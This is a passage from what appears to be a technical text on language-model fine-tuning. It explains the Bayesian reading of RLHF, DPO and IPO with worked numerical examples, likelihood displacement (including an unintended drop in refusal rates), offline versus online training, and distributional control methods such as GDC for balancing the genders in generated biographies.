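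In some cases the reward is evidence in the full sense, because exp(r) is proportional to a likelihood. If r(x) is the logarithm of the probability that x is inoffensive, then at β = 1 the posterior is the base model conditioned on being inoffensive. Human choices can also provide such a likelihood. Suppose we draw one of the four replies from the base model, show a labeller all four, and the labeller picks the one we drew. Under the reward model's formula, the likelihood of this choice is 0.054 if we drew A, 0.147 if we drew B, and 0.399 if we drew C, with the same value for D. These likelihoods are proportional to exp(r), so Bayes' rule gives A, B, C and D probabilities of 0.179, 0.292, 0.397 and 0.132, which is exactly the posterior at β = 1.

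At β = 0.1, the same reasoning requires ten labellers who choose independently and all pick the same reply, but there is only one reward model, and the formula counts its score ten times. If a developer rescales the reward, as Ziegler and colleagues did, even the comparison with labellers fails, because a reward difference of 1 no longer corresponds to fixed odds that a labeller prefers one reply to another.

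For this reason, Fan uses more careful terms, calling exp(r/β) a *pseudo-likelihood* and the optimum a *Gibbs posterior*, the product of a "generalized" Bayesian update. Such an update combines a prior with a measure of how good each possibility is, without claiming that the measure is the probability of any observation. This keeps the algebra, including the identity for J and the split between modelling and inference. But without a true likelihood, the evidence is no longer guaranteed to have the right strength, so in RLHF someone has to set that strength by choosing β.

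If β expresses how much weight the reward deserves, a more reliable reward model should tolerate a smaller β. *Unpacking DPO and PPO* (2024) reports this pattern. As β shrank, overall performance dropped sharply with a reward model of 13 billion parameters but fell much less with one of 70 billion. The exception was AlpacaEval, a test in which GPT-4 judges the answers. There, the lowest β gave the best score. The reward models had been trained on GPT-4's preferences, so their scores were very good evidence of how GPT-4 would judge an answer.

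## Direct preference optimisation

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains a language model on human comparisons without a separate reward model or reinforcement learning. RLHF first turns the comparisons into a reward and then searches for the best model under that reward. In *Direct Preference Optimization*, Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) inverted the formula for the posterior so that it gives the reward under which a given model would be optimal. A developer can therefore train the model directly so that its implied reward predicts what people chose.

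### The Bradley–Terry model

The method needs an assumption about how rewards lead to choices. The usual one comes from the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry, who published a model of paired comparisons in 1952. Each reply has a score, and the probability that a person prefers reply w to reply l is

P(w over l) = exp(r(w)) / (exp(r(w)) + exp(r(l))) = σ(r(w) − r(l)).

This is the formula for a labeller's choice among four replies, reduced to two. If the two scores are equal, people prefer each reply half the time. With a gap of 1, they prefer the higher-scored reply 73% of the time, and with a gap of 2, 88%. The probabilities depend only on these gaps, and the gaps add up. If people prefer C to B 73% of the time and B to A 73% of the time, then under this model they must prefer C to A 88% of the time.

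### From the posterior to the loss

The posterior is π*(x) = π0(x)·exp(r(x)/β)/Z. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

r(x) = β · ln(π*(x)/π0(x)) + β · ln Z.

Nobody can compute Z for real texts, so this doesn't give the reward itself. But the Bradley–Terry model uses only the difference between two rewards, and Z is the same for all replies to one prompt. In the subtraction it cancels:

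r(w) − r(l) = β · ln(π*(w)/π0(w)) − β · ln(π*(l)/π0(l)).

The right-hand side contains only the probabilities that two language models give to two texts. Rafailov and colleagues put the trainable model πθ in place of π* and choose the weights that make the recorded human choices as probable as possible. This means minimising the average, over all recorded pairs, of

L = −ln σ(β · ln(πθ(w)/π0(w)) − β · ln(πθ(l)/π0(l))),

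where w is the reply that the labeller preferred. They call β·ln(πθ(x)/π0(x)) the model's *implicit reward*. For the four replies at β = 1, the posterior has these implicit rewards:

| Reply | True reward | π*(x)/π0(x) | Implicit reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0.358 | −1.027 |
| B | 1 | 0.973 | −0.027 |
| C | 2 | 2.646 | 0.973 |
| D | 2 | 2.646 | 0.973 |

C's implicit reward exceeds A's by 0.973 + 1.027 = 2, which equals the difference between their true rewards, so the posterior predicts that people prefer C to A with probability 0.88. Each implicit reward is the true reward minus the constant ln Z = 1.027, which affects neither the predicted choices nor the posterior.

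With a smaller β, the model must move further from the reference model to predict the same choices. At β = 0.5, the log-ratios of C and A must differ by 4 instead of 2.

### What a training step does

For one pair, a training step raises the log-probability of the preferred reply and lowers that of the other. The step's weight is β times the probability that the model currently gives to the opposite choice. At the start, all implicit rewards are zero and that probability is one half. At the posterior, the steps cancel on average. C wins 88% of its comparisons with A, each with a weight of 0.12β, and A wins the other 12%, each with a weight of 0.88β, so A's probability stays the same. Rafailov and colleagues found that a version without this weighting could make the model degenerate.

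DPO takes little computation because it only needs the probabilities of existing replies under πθ and π0. It doesn't need to generate new replies or train the extra network that PPO usually uses to estimate the expected reward.

### Maximum likelihood on choices

Unlike RLHF, DPO doesn't minimise the reverse KL from the model to the posterior. Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee (2025), in *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It*, worked out what it minimises when comparisons are unlimited:

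Σ n(x, x′) · KL(true choice || predicted choice),

where n(x, x′) is the number of times the dataset compares x with x′. The truth comes first, which makes this a forward KL, although Gopalan and colleagues label it reverse. It also compares distributions over which of two replies wins, and not distributions over texts. For C against A, the base model predicts 50% where the truth is 88%, a divergence of 0.33, and at the posterior the divergence is zero.

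DPO is therefore variational inference only in a loose sense. Its ideal solution is the posterior, and it is optimised over the models that the weights can express, but its measure of the remaining error differs from that of variational inference. This difference doesn't change the solution when the error can reach zero, which requires a model able to express the posterior and enough comparisons that also cover the possible replies.

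Suppose the dataset compares only A with C. The loss then depends only on the ratio of C's probability to A's, and any model with the posterior's ratio of 2.2 minimises it. One such model returns D 96.8% of the time, C 2.2%, A 1.0% and practically never B. Its J is −0.81, against 1.03 for the posterior, because it is so far from the base model, but its DPO loss is the same, since the loss contains no term for D. Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2023), in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, give a similar example for a related loss, with three actions and infinitely many optimal models. Comparing A with B, B with C and C with D would single out the posterior, but no dataset links all possible texts in this way, so for most texts the result depends on how the network generalises.

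Limited capacity can cause DPO to lower the average reward even with unlimited, error-free comparisons. In an example from Gopalan and colleagues, a good reply has reward 2, the best reply has reward 3 and a poor reply has reward 1, and the base model returns each a third of the time. The model has one adjustable weight θ and gives the three replies probabilities proportional to e^θ, e^−θ and 1, so it can make the good reply more likely only by making the best one less likely. Nearly all comparisons are between the good reply and the poor one. People tend to prefer the good reply, so DPO raises θ. If the dataset contains only those comparisons and β = 1, the good reply ends with probability 0.67, the best with 0.09 and the poor one with 0.24, and the average reward falls from 2 to 1.85. RLHF with the true rewards lowers θ and reaches an average reward of about 2.4. Its average reward can't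 end below 2, because the unchanged base model already has a J of 2.

Gopalan and colleagues propose adding auxiliary variables to the loss to make up for what the model can't express. In their experiments, this version agreed with held-out human preferences better than plain DPO did. Zhang describes a similar limit for methods that fit log-ratios by least squares. These methods have the same optimum as KL-penalised reinforcement learning if the model can express that optimum and the data cover all replies. Otherwise, they minimise the average squared error of the log-ratios instead of the reverse KL.

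A bigger network would help with the model's limits but not with preferences that don't fit Bradley–Terry. Suppose people prefer C to B, B to A and C to A, each 73% of the time. The ranking is consistent, but under Bradley–Terry the first two figures imply 88% for C over A, so no rewards fit all three. In *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization*, Wills, Li and colleagues (2026) measure this misfit by adding up the log-odds around each triangle of replies, here 1 + 1 − 1 = 1, and averaging the squares. The measure is zero exactly when Bradley–Terry holds. Under some boundedness assumptions, they prove that the misfit sets a lower bound on the excess loss, which extra capacity cannot remove.

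RLHF has the same problem, since its reward model usually assumes Bradley–Terry too. Azar and colleagues prove that DPO and RLHF with a perfectly fitted reward model have the same optimum whether or not that assumption is true, as long as a best-fitting reward exists. The misfit is therefore a flaw in the optimum itself, unlike poor coverage and limited capacity, which prevent training from reaching it.

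### Near-certain preferences and IPO

Datasets often contain one judgement per pair, so the winner has won every recorded comparison. Suppose one person compared C with A and chose C. The DPO loss keeps falling as the gap between the implicit rewards of C and A grows, so training keeps pushing A's probability towards zero. A larger β doesn't help, because it only rescales the gap. Azar and colleagues conclude that the KL penalty gets weaker as preferences approach certainty and has no effect in the limit. If 80% of people prefer C, three labellers will all choose C about half the time, so a small sample is enough to make the preference look certain.

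A reward model would also need infinite rewards to fit such data perfectly. In practice it underfits, partly because developers regularise it, so the rewards stay finite and the penalty still works. DPO lacks this protection because it doesn't train a separate reward model.

Azar and colleagues propose *identity preference optimisation* (IPO), which replaces the reward with the probability that a reply beats a random reply from the model that supplied the data. That probability never exceeds one, so it can't overwhelm the KL penalty. The loss for one pair is

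(ln(πθ(w)/π0(w)) − ln(πθ(l)/π0(l)) − 1/(2β))².

IPO training moves the gap between the two log-ratios towards 1/(2β), and the loss penalises overshooting as much as falling short. If the base model produces two replies equally often and everyone prefers the same one, IPO gives the preferred reply a probability of 0.51 at β = 10, 0.62 at β = 1 and 0.99 at β = 0.1. DPO drives this probability towards 1 at all three values of β.

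Azar and colleagues confirmed this in simulations with three actions and one comparison per pair. After 18,000 training steps, DPO had put nearly all the probability on the winning action at every β, while IPO stayed close to the uniform starting point when β was large. The simulations involved no language model, and Azar and colleagues acknowledge that stopping early limits the effect in real training.

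IPO has a different target, so it doesn't approximate the RLHF posterior any better. *Explicit Preference Optimization* (2025) describes it as the RLHF objective with a different reward. If the rival replies come from the base model, the IPO rewards of A, B, C and D are 0.35, 0.57, 0.76 and 0.76, and at β = 1 their target probabilities are 0.43, 0.32, 0.19 and 0.06. This target is much closer to the base model than the posterior under the original rewards is, so a developer who wants a comparable change has to choose a smaller β.

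*Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (2024) points out that even a model with zero IPO loss may give the preferred reply a lower probability than its rival, if the base model gave the rival a much higher probability. The exact RLHF posterior behaves in the same way, so this need not be a defect. People prefer D to A 88% of the time, but the posterior returns A more often, 18% against 13%, because the base model returned A ten times as often as D. Wills and colleagues therefore assess DPO by whether the probability ratio between two replies has shifted towards the preferred one, relative to the base model.

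*Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023) describes a more practical limitation. IPO, like DPO, controls the ratio between two replies' probabilities but doesn't keep either probability close to its value under the base model.

### When the preferred reply becomes rarer

The loss can fall even when both replies in a pair lose probability, as long as the rejected one loses more. Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, use the term *likelihood displacement* for cases where the average log-probability of the preferred replies falls during training along with the loss. This isn't always a mistake. For example, people prefer B to A 73% of the time, but the posterior returns B slightly less often than the base model did because C and D are better still. Displacement is harmful when the probability moves to replies that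 are worse than the preferred one.

Razin and colleagues produced the effect in a very simple setting. They trained three models of one to eight billion parameters to agree or disagree with a statement in a single token, then ran DPO on one prompt with one pair of tokens. When they trained OLMo-1B to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to 0.01 at its lowest, averaged over ten runs, and the probability of "Yes" rose. When they trained Llama-3-8B to prefer "Sure" to "Yes", the probability of "Sure" fell from 0.98 to 0.39, and "No", "Never" and "Maybe" were among the tokens that became more likely.

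A network computes a token's logit as the inner product of the hidden state, a vector that represents the text so far, and a vector for that token. Training on a preference pair moves the hidden state in the direction of the preferred token's vector minus the rejected token's vector, so whatever the two vectors have in common cancels.

Suppose the lists have two entries, the first of which represents negation. Let "No" be (3, 1), "Never" be (3, −1) and "Yes" be (−3, 2). Subtracting "Never" from "No" gives (0, 2), which has a zero in the negation entry. Moving the hidden state by that amount adds 2 to the logit of "No", subtracts 2 from that of "Never" and adds 4 to that of "Yes". If the probabilities of "No", "Never" and "Yes" were 0.90, 0.05 and 0.05, they become 0.71, 0.001 and 0.29. "No" is now far more likely relative to "Never", but "Yes" is also about six times as likely as before.

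This matters for safety training. Razin and colleagues took two chat models that already refused most unsafe requests, had each model write two replies per request, and then trained it with DPO to prefer refusals. In more than 70% of the pairs, both replies were refusals, so they were similar to each other, like "No" and "Never". After training, the refusal rate on the training requests fell from 74.4% to 33.4% for Llama-3-8B-Instruct and from 80.5% to 54.8% for Gemma-2B-IT, with similar drops on held-out requests.

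Razin and colleagues' remedy is to choose better preference pairs. They derived a score for how similar two replies are in the model's hidden states, and it correctly ranked subsets of ordinary preference data by how much displacement each caused. Training on only the 5% of pairs whose replies were least similar prevented the drop in refusals. Adding an ordinary imitation term for the preferred replies also prevented it, but raised refusal rates less. Switching to IPO does not solve the problem, since the single-token experiments gave similar results with it. They think displacement is often benign in general instruction training, where DPO has a good record.

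### Offline and online training

Standard DPO is *offline*, meaning that it trains on pairs collected beforehand and the model generates no text during training. In 2023 DPO looked like a clear improvement on PPO. Rafailov and colleagues tested both on film reviews, with a sentiment classifier as the true reward. DPO achieved higher reward at every KL divergence from the base model, even when PPO had direct access to the classifier. Both methods have the same target, so DPO approximated it better. On Reddit posts, GPT-4 rated DPO's summaries above human-written ones in about 61% of cases, compared with 57% for PPO's. The largest models in these tests had about six billion parameters.

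The weakness of offline training is that it doesn't check which replies become more probable. *Direct Preference Density Alignment for Conversational Audio Equalization* (2026) reports that offline DPO with a small β made a model break the fixed format it had to answer in. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) is a reinforcement learning method that samples several replies per prompt and compares each one's reward with the group's average. With GRPO, the model kept to the format every time, even with no KL penalty, because it wrote its own replies during training and any badly formatted one immediately received a reward of −1.

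DPO can work the same way. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes *online DPO*, in which the current model writes several replies to each prompt at every step, a reward model scores them, and the best and worst form a new pair for the DPO loss. This brings back the reward model and the computation needed for sampling, but still requires no network to estimate expected rewards.

Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, measured how much the fresh replies contribute. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct separately on mathematics problems, where a program checked the answers, and on ordinary chat requests, where a reward model scored the replies. The DPO runs differed in how often the copy of the model that wrote the replies received the latest weights: never, every few steps or at every step.

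| Training | Correct on Math500 | AlpacaEval win rate, GPT-4o as judge |
|---|---|---|
| None | 47.4% | 32.0% |
| Offline DPO | 53.7% | 39.4% |
| DPO, new weights every 10 steps | 57.2% | 61.1% |
| Online DPO | 58.7% | 62.8% |
| GRPO | 58.1% | 59.1% |

Offline DPO achieved about half of the possible gain in mathematics and a quarter of it in chat. The differences among the other methods on Math500 are about as large as the standard errors, so using fresh replies mattered much more than choosing between the DPO loss and GRPO. In mathematics, updating the model that writes the replies every 100 steps worked as well as updating it every step, but training on chat was too unstable at that interval. The probabilities of the preferred replies didn't fall much in the mathematics runs, and adding an imitation term to keep them high didn't help.

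Online training doesn't correct a flawed reward. The model trained only on chat dropped from 47.4% to 35.0% on Math500, and its replies got longer because the reward model gave longer replies higher scores.

In a larger comparison, *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?* (Li, 2026), the gaps between methods varied by benchmark. The study covered about 240 training runs on Qwen 2.5 models with shared code and data. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, a 1.5-billion-parameter model reached 58.0% with a variant of GRPO, 54.4% by imitating correct solutions and 49.1% with DPO. This GRPO variant had no KL penalty, so the gap reflects a different target as well as fresh replies. On the harder MATH problems, the methods finished within 0.54 points of each other. Li suggests that the training mostly affected the format of the answers. The untrained 3-billion-parameter model, for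 instance, scored 62.9% under lenient marking and 10.7% under strict marking.

Li also compared DPO with 19 variants, including IPO, in five runs each, and found none significantly better. With a 7-billion-parameter model, DPO reached 83.9% and imitation 76.4%, whereas imitation had done better than DPO with the smaller model. Li ran no online method at the larger size, so we can't tell from this study whether the advantage of online training lasts as models grow.

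Online training is also useful when preferences are circular, so that no reward can represent them. According to *Provably Efficient Direct Primal-Dual Optimization for Constrained Preference Learning* (2025), minimising the IPO loss on online comparisons is equivalent to finding a Nash equilibrium through self-play. At that equilibrium, no rival model could do better against the trained one, once the penalty for moving away from the base model is included. *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* (2025) lists the ability to handle circular preferences and a bounded reward among IPO's advantages over DPO.

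Lambert still lists direct alignment methods such as DPO among the core techniques in the November 2026 edition of the textbook, and their lower cost is a good reason to keep using them. A research agent may need a long series of searches to produce a single answer, so generating new attempts at every training step is expensive. *OffSeeker* (2026) therefore generated all attempts in advance, used a language model to score them, and paired the two best with the two worst for each task. This produced about 21,000 pairs for offline DPO, which required no searches during training.

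## Balancing biographies: training towards a target distribution

RLHF and DPO both learn from judgements of individual replies, but some requirements apply only to a model's output as a whole. Khalifa and colleagues trained GPT-2 further on 700,000 Wikipedia biographies and found that only 7.4% of the biographies it then wrote were about women, compared with about 19% on Wikipedia. (They sampled with top-p at 0.9, which cuts off unlikely tokens and may have contributed to the gap.) No single biography was wrong, so the researchers set a requirement for the whole distribution, that half of the biographies be about women. Their method, *Generation with Distributional Control* (GDC), first finds the distribution that meets this requirement with the least change to the base model, then trains a model towards it.

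### Why rewarding single texts is not enough

GDC describes texts by *features*. Let φ(x) be 1 if biography x is about a woman and 0 otherwise. A requirement fixes the average of φ over everything the model writes. If the average must be 1, every biography has to be about a woman. An average of 0.5 constrains only the set as a whole, so any given biography may be about a woman or a man.

Suppose a reward gives a points to each biography of a woman and b points to each biography of a man. If a share s of the output is about women, the average reward is

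s·a + (1 − s)·b,

which is a straight line in s. It is highest at s = 1 if a is larger and at s = 0 if b is larger. If a equals b, every share is equally good. No choice of a and b makes one half the best share.

A KL penalty turns this line into a curve, so intermediate shares become possible. Starting from 7.4% women, a reward of 1 for biographies of women and 0 for the rest gives an optimum with 17.8% women at β = 1 and 99.9% at β = 0.1. A developer who wants one half could search for the right β, which is about 0.40, but for a base model that starts at 20% it would be 0.72. The desired share is not part of the reward, and the reward that produces it depends on the base model. With GDC, the developer states the share and the algorithm computes the reward.

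### The closest distribution that meets the averages

In the four-reply example, let A and B be biographies of men and C and D biographies of women, so the base model writes about women 20% of the time. A model that returns A half the time and D half the time is balanced, but it has dropped B and C for no reason. Among all distributions with the required average, GDC therefore picks the one with the smallest KL(p||π0). It has the form

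p(x) = π0(x) · exp(λ·φ(x)) / Z,

where λ is a number that gives φ the required average. With several features, λ·φ(x) is a sum with one λ for each. Here λ is ln 4 = 1.39, which multiplies the weights of C and D by four. The probabilities of A, B, C and D become 0.3125, 0.1875, 0.375 and 0.125. C is still three times as likely as D.

To see why no other distribution is closer, take any distribution c with the same average, μ, and split its divergence from the base model:

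KL(c||π0) = Σ c(x) · ln(c(x)/p(x)) + Σ c(x) · ln(p(x)/π0(x)).

The first sum is KL(c||p). In the second, ln(p(x)/π0(x)) equals λ·φ(x) − ln Z, and its average under c is λ·μ − ln Z. Its average under p is the same number, because p has the same μ, and that average is KL(p||π0). So

KL(c||π0) = KL(c||p) + KL(p||π0).

Any rival's divergence from the base model equals its divergence from p plus p's divergence from the base model. For the model that returns only A and D, this gives 1.15 = 0.93 + 0.22. If the base model is uniform, minimising the divergence from it is the same as maximising entropy, so the general solution is known as the *maximum-entropy* distribution.

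When every text must comply, λ has to grow without limit. C and D together have 97% of the probability at λ = 5 and 99.98% at λ = 10, and they reach 100% only in the limit, where A and B have zero probability. C and D share the same factor, which cancels in normalisation, so they keep their original proportions, with probabilities of 0.75 and 0.25. This is the *filtered distribution*, the same target π0(x)·b(x)/Z as for the chatbot that must never curse. RLHF with a reward of 1 for compliance replaces λ with the finite number 1/β, so its optimum can get close to this target but not reach it.

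In a doctoral thesis, *Aligning language models with human preferences*, Korbak (2024) calls RLHF a special case of distribution matching, which is "strictly more general". However, the formula for p is the RLHF posterior with λ·φ(x) in place of r(x)/β, and any distribution that gives every text some probability is the RLHF posterior for some reward. Distribution matching is more general in that it lets a developer specify averages and absolute prohibitions directly, and choose a divergence other than the reverse KL.

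### Fitting λ from samples

For a single yes-or-no feature and a target of one half, exp(λ) is the ratio of the two base shares. For the biographies this ratio is 0.926/0.074 = 12.5, so λ is 2.53. There is no simple formula for several overlapping features, so GDC fits their λ values by *importance sampling*, which estimates averages under one distribution from weighted samples of another.

The algorithm draws 20,000 texts from the base model and gives each the weight exp(λ·φ(x)). The weighted average of φ estimates its average under the target with that λ. Suppose 74 of 1,000 sampled biographies are about women. At λ = 1, their total weight is 201 against 926 for the men, a share of 18%. At λ = 2, their weight is 547, or 37%, and at λ = 2.53 the two totals are equal. Gradient descent adjusts λ until the weighted averages match the requirements, using the same sample throughout.

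### Distributional policy gradient

The formula for p gives the relative probability of any two texts, but it doesn't provide a way to write one. GDC therefore trains a model πθ to approximate p with *distributional policy gradient* (DPG), an algorithm from 2019. DPG minimises the forward KL, KL(p||πθ), whereas RLHF minimises a reverse KL. This means raising the average of ln πθ(x) over texts from p, as in ordinary training on a dataset. Since nobody can draw texts from p directly, DPG draws them from a *proposal* distribution q and corrects for the difference with a weight. For each text x, it changes the weights of the network in proportion to

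(P(x)/q(x)) · ∇ ln πθ(x),

where P(x) = π0(x)·exp(λ·φ(x)) is the target before normalisation. Leaving out Z only rescales the steps.

The proposal q starts as the base model, so the model being trained, πθ, in effect imitates the base model's own texts, with each biography of a woman weighted 12.5 times as heavily as one of a man. Whenever DPG estimates that πθ is closer to the target than q is, it replaces q with πθ. This helps most with rare features. If one text in 10,000 contains a required word, a batch of 2,048 base-model texts contains no example about four times out of five. In tests with "US", "Paris" and "Vampire", Khalifa and colleagues found that updating the proposal sped up training, especially for rarer words.

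When q is the current model, P(x)/πθ(x) stands where an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm would have the reward. In *On Reinforcement Learning and Distribution Matching*, Korbak and colleagues show why DPG nevertheless isn't reward maximisation. The average of this supposed reward over the model's own texts is

Σ πθ(x) · P(x)/πθ(x) = Σ P(x) = Z,

which is the same for every model. In the four-reply example, the base model gets 1 for A and B and 4 for C and D, an average of 1.6. A model that returns all four equally often gets 2, 1.2, 2.4 and 0.8, and the average is again 1.6. There is nothing to maximise.

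When a reward depends on θ, the gradient of its average has one term for the change in the model's probabilities and another for the change in the rewards. With a KL penalty, the second term is zero. In DPG, the second term would exactly cancel the first, so DPG uses only the first, and following it lowers the forward KL.

The resemblance is still useful because it lets us add a *baseline* to DPG, a standard trick for reducing noise in reinforcement learning. It subtracts the average reward from each reward, which leaves the average gradient unchanged. For DPG that average is Z, which stays constant throughout training, so every batch helps to estimate it. The baseline also gives a negative weight to any text that breaks an absolute rule, so the step makes that text less likely. Without the baseline, the text would have weight zero and no effect.

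Korbak and colleagues tested this on GPT-2 with the requirement that each text contain the word "amazing". With 256 texts per batch, DPG with a baseline got the word into half of the model's texts after a million samples. Without a baseline, DPG never reached half.

### Seventeen requirements on single texts

Reinforcement learning can also handle requirements on single texts, so Khalifa and colleagues used 17 such requirements to compare it directly with their method. They trained GPT-2 with 117 million parameters on nine single words, four lists of topic words and four classifier labels, such as "very positive" or "clickbait". The first rival method used a basic reinforcement learning algorithm to maximise the average of φ, the second used the same algorithm to maximise the average of P(x), and the third was the PPO method of Ziegler and colleagues, with its KL penalty.

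The first rival method quickly reached high compliance but degenerated into phrases such as "high quality performance high quality performance product". The second converged on one fluent sentence. In the "very positive" test, all 10,000 of its samples thanked the reader for supporting the community's journalism. Its objective favours this collapse, because the average of P(x) is highest when the model always returns the single text with the largest P(x).

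With the penalty, PPO produced compliant text slightly more often than GDC on average, but its training was less stable, and its output had little variety in 5 of the 17 tests. In the "very positive" test, one sentence about journalism appeared 4,418 times in 10,000 samples, and another sentence appeared 3,560 times. For any fixed β above zero, the optimum of the penalised objective keeps all compliant texts in their original proportions, so this repetition was a failure to reach the target.

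GDC ended closest to its target, moved least from GPT-2 and had the most varied output. Its compliance was below 100% but still rising when training stopped. Khalifa and colleagues point out that full compliance is trivial if variety doesn't matter, because a model can just repeat one compliant sentence.

### The biographies

In the first two biography runs, the conditions applied only to the biographies as a whole. In the other four, every biography also had to be about someone in a given profession. The arrows show the share before and after training.

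| Run | Required share | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Women 50% | 7.4% → 36.7% |
| 2 | Art 40% | 10.9% → 31.6% |
| | Science 40% | 1.5% → 20.1% |
| | Business and politics 10% | 10.9% → 10.2% |
| | Sports 10% | 19.5% → 11.9% |
| 3 | Women 50% | 7.4% → 31.9% |
| | Sports 100% | 17.5% → 92.9% |
| 4 | Women 50% | 7.4% → 36.6% |
| | Art 100% | 11.4% → 88.6% |
| 5 | Women 50% | 7.4% → 37.7% |
| | Business and politics 100% | 10.1% → 82.4% |
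| 6 | Women 50% | 7.4% → 28.8% |
| | Science 100% | 1.2% → 74.7% |

Every share moved towards its target. The second run raised the shares of two professions, lowered that of a third and left that of a fourth almost unchanged. But none of the shares that had to rise reached its target.

The target in the first run may itself have contained fewer than 50% women, which would explain part of the shortfall. GDC stopped adjusting λ once the squared error of the estimated averages was below 0.01, and for a single feature that tolerance accepts any share between 40% and 60%. The result of 36.7% is below this range, so training also fell short of the target.

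The forward KL helps to explain why. A model that produced 36.7% women but otherwise matched the balanced target would have a divergence of only 0.04 from it, compared with 0.65 for the base model. Little divergence would be left to reduce, although a user would still see almost two men for every woman.

In the runs that required a profession, professions that were rarer at the start had lower final shares, even though training did not affect them less. Training multiplied the odds of a scientist by about 240 and the odds of an athlete by about 60, but scientists started at only 1.2%. Women scientists were rarer still. If gender and profession were independent in the base model, the 20,000 samples used to fit λ would contain only about 18, too few for a precise estimate.

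The results also depend on the detectors, which used the share of female pronouns to identify biographies of women and word lists to identify professions. The science list includes "student" and "historian". One published sample describes an "american actress" and then continues "he is also a journalist". Even a model that matched the target distribution perfectly would reproduce any such errors in the detectors.

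### Other divergences

Training towards the target does not require the forward KL. In *Aligning Language Models with Preferences through f-divergence Minimization*, Go, Korbak and colleagues (2023) extended DPG to a family of divergences and called the result *f-DPG*. Each divergence converts the ratio p(x)/πθ(x) into a different number, which replaces the reward. The table shows these numbers, shifted by a constant so that a text gets zero when πθ(x) = p(x).

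| Divergence | Text ten times too rare | Text ten times too common | Text impossible under the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forward KL | 9 | −0.9 | −1 |
| Reverse KL | 2.3 | −2.3 | −∞ |
| Total variation | 0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| Jensen–Shannon | 1.7 | −0.6 | −0.7 |

Total variation is half the sum of the absolute differences between the two distributions' probabilities. The Jensen–Shannon divergence is the sum of the KL divergences of each distribution from their average.

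With the forward KL, a single rare text can dominate a batch, which makes training noisy. The reverse KL penalises texts that the target almost excludes, so the model concentrates on texts to which the target gives high probability. It can't be used for a filtered distribution, because a softmax gives every forbidden text some probability, which makes the divergence infinite. Total variation has bounded rewards, but they jump from −0.5 to 0.5 when a text's probability goes from slightly too high to slightly too low.

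One might expect each divergence to produce the model that scores best on that same divergence. Go and colleagues mostly found otherwise. When they required a particular word, training with the forward KL gave the worst result of all the usable methods even when they measured the result by the forward KL, probably because of the noise. On a version of the biography task with women at 50% and science at 100%, all three alternatives beat it. Reverse KL came closest to the requirements but appeared to reduce variety. (GDC approximates the 100% with a large finite λ, so the reverse KL stays finite here.)

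The Jensen–Shannon divergence balanced compliance and variety well in every experiment, and Go and colleagues recommend it as a reasonable default. On a sentiment task, the ranking of the divergences held as they scaled GPT-2 from 117 million to 1.5 billion parameters. A later variant, α-DPG, lets the developer choose a point between the forward and the reverse KL.

In another test, the network could represent the target distribution exactly. Training with reverse KL still lost variety early on, but then recovered and covered the rest of the target. This supports the view that reverse KL stays narrow because the network can't match the target exactly.

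### Balance in newer models

Newer chat models have similar imbalances. When Gemma-2-9B-IT wrote children's stories about a lawyer, the lawyer was female in only 18% of them, although women made up 41% of American lawyers in 2024. In *Calibrating Generative Models to Distributional Constraints*, Smith, Diamant and Trippe (2025) trained this model towards equal numbers of male and female characters in eight professions. Asking for balance in the prompt had reduced the imbalance but left a large gap.

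They tried two methods. The first fits λ from base-model samples, as GDC does, and then uses λ·φ(x) as the reward in reinforcement learning with a KL penalty at β = 1. The ordinary RLHF objective can thus balance a distribution, provided that somebody computes the right reward first. The second method never computes λ. It minimises

(average of φ − required average)² + w · KL(πθ||π0),

where w is a small positive number. This penalises the missing share directly. At w = 0.01, having 36.7% women instead of 50% would cost as much as a divergence of 1.8 from the base model, so the model has a strong incentive to close a gap that the forward KL hardly registers.

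GDC reduced the imbalance by about 81%, and the first new method did slightly better. The second reduced it by up to 94%, but it also moved the model further from the base model. Smith and colleagues also checked six professions they had left out of training. Four became significantly more balanced, but two became less balanced, so the correction doesn't reliably carry over to new prompts.

In simulations, both methods removed 80–90% of the error for a feature that occurred once in a hundred samples, but only about half for one that occurred once in a thousand. The second method coped with 1,000 requirements, but fitting λ usually failed with more than 30, even with 100,000 samples, because no weighting of the sampled outputs met all the requirements at once.

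In *Controlling Distributional Bias in Multi-Round LLM Generation via KL-Optimized Fine-Tuning*, Jiang, Keleg and colleagues (2026) control a much simpler distribution. Their model writes a special token for an attribute, such as "male" or "female", before it writes the text. The forward KL between the required shares and the probabilities of these few tokens is easy to compute exactly, so training needs no importance sampling. A second loss trains the model to write text that matches the token.

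They prompted Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct 100 times for each of a set of British occupations and measured how far the share of each gender was from one half:

| Method | Average error |
|---|---|
| No change | 0.308 |
| Required shares stated in the prompt | 0.331 |
| DPO | 0.500 |
| Imitation of balanced examples | 0.080 |
| Special tokens | 0.046 |

A model that picks the same gender every time gets an error of 0.500. DPO was a poor fit for this task because each gender in balanced data is preferred as often as it is rejected, so the comparisons contain no preference between them. The ideal DPO solution therefore keeps the reference model's gender mix, and the trained models did even worse than this ideal solution. Plain imitation of balanced examples was a strong competitor to the special tokens, and with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct it beat them on both gender-balance tests.

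Software can also balance the biographies without any training. If it keeps every biography of a woman and a random 8% of those of men, the remaining biographies follow the maximum-entropy target exactly, but the software discards 85% of what the model writes. *Counting Worlds Branching Time Semantics for post-hoc Bias Mitigation in generative AI* (2026) proposes a running count instead. In its example, an image generator has drawn nine male and three female engineers, and the software removes further images of men until the balance is restored. A running count works only if the software sees the whole series of outputs, whereas a balanced model also works when thousands of users each ask for one biography.

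## Proving theorems in Lean: correctness and variety of answers

Lean is a proof assistant, a program that verifies every step of a mathematical proof written in a formal language. It is a far more reliable checker than the word lists that sorted biographies by profession, which made mistakes. A developer can give a reward of 1 to each proof that Lean accepts and 0 to everything else, then train a model on those rewards. Researchers call this *reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards* (RLVR), and it has become the standard way to train models for mathematics and code.

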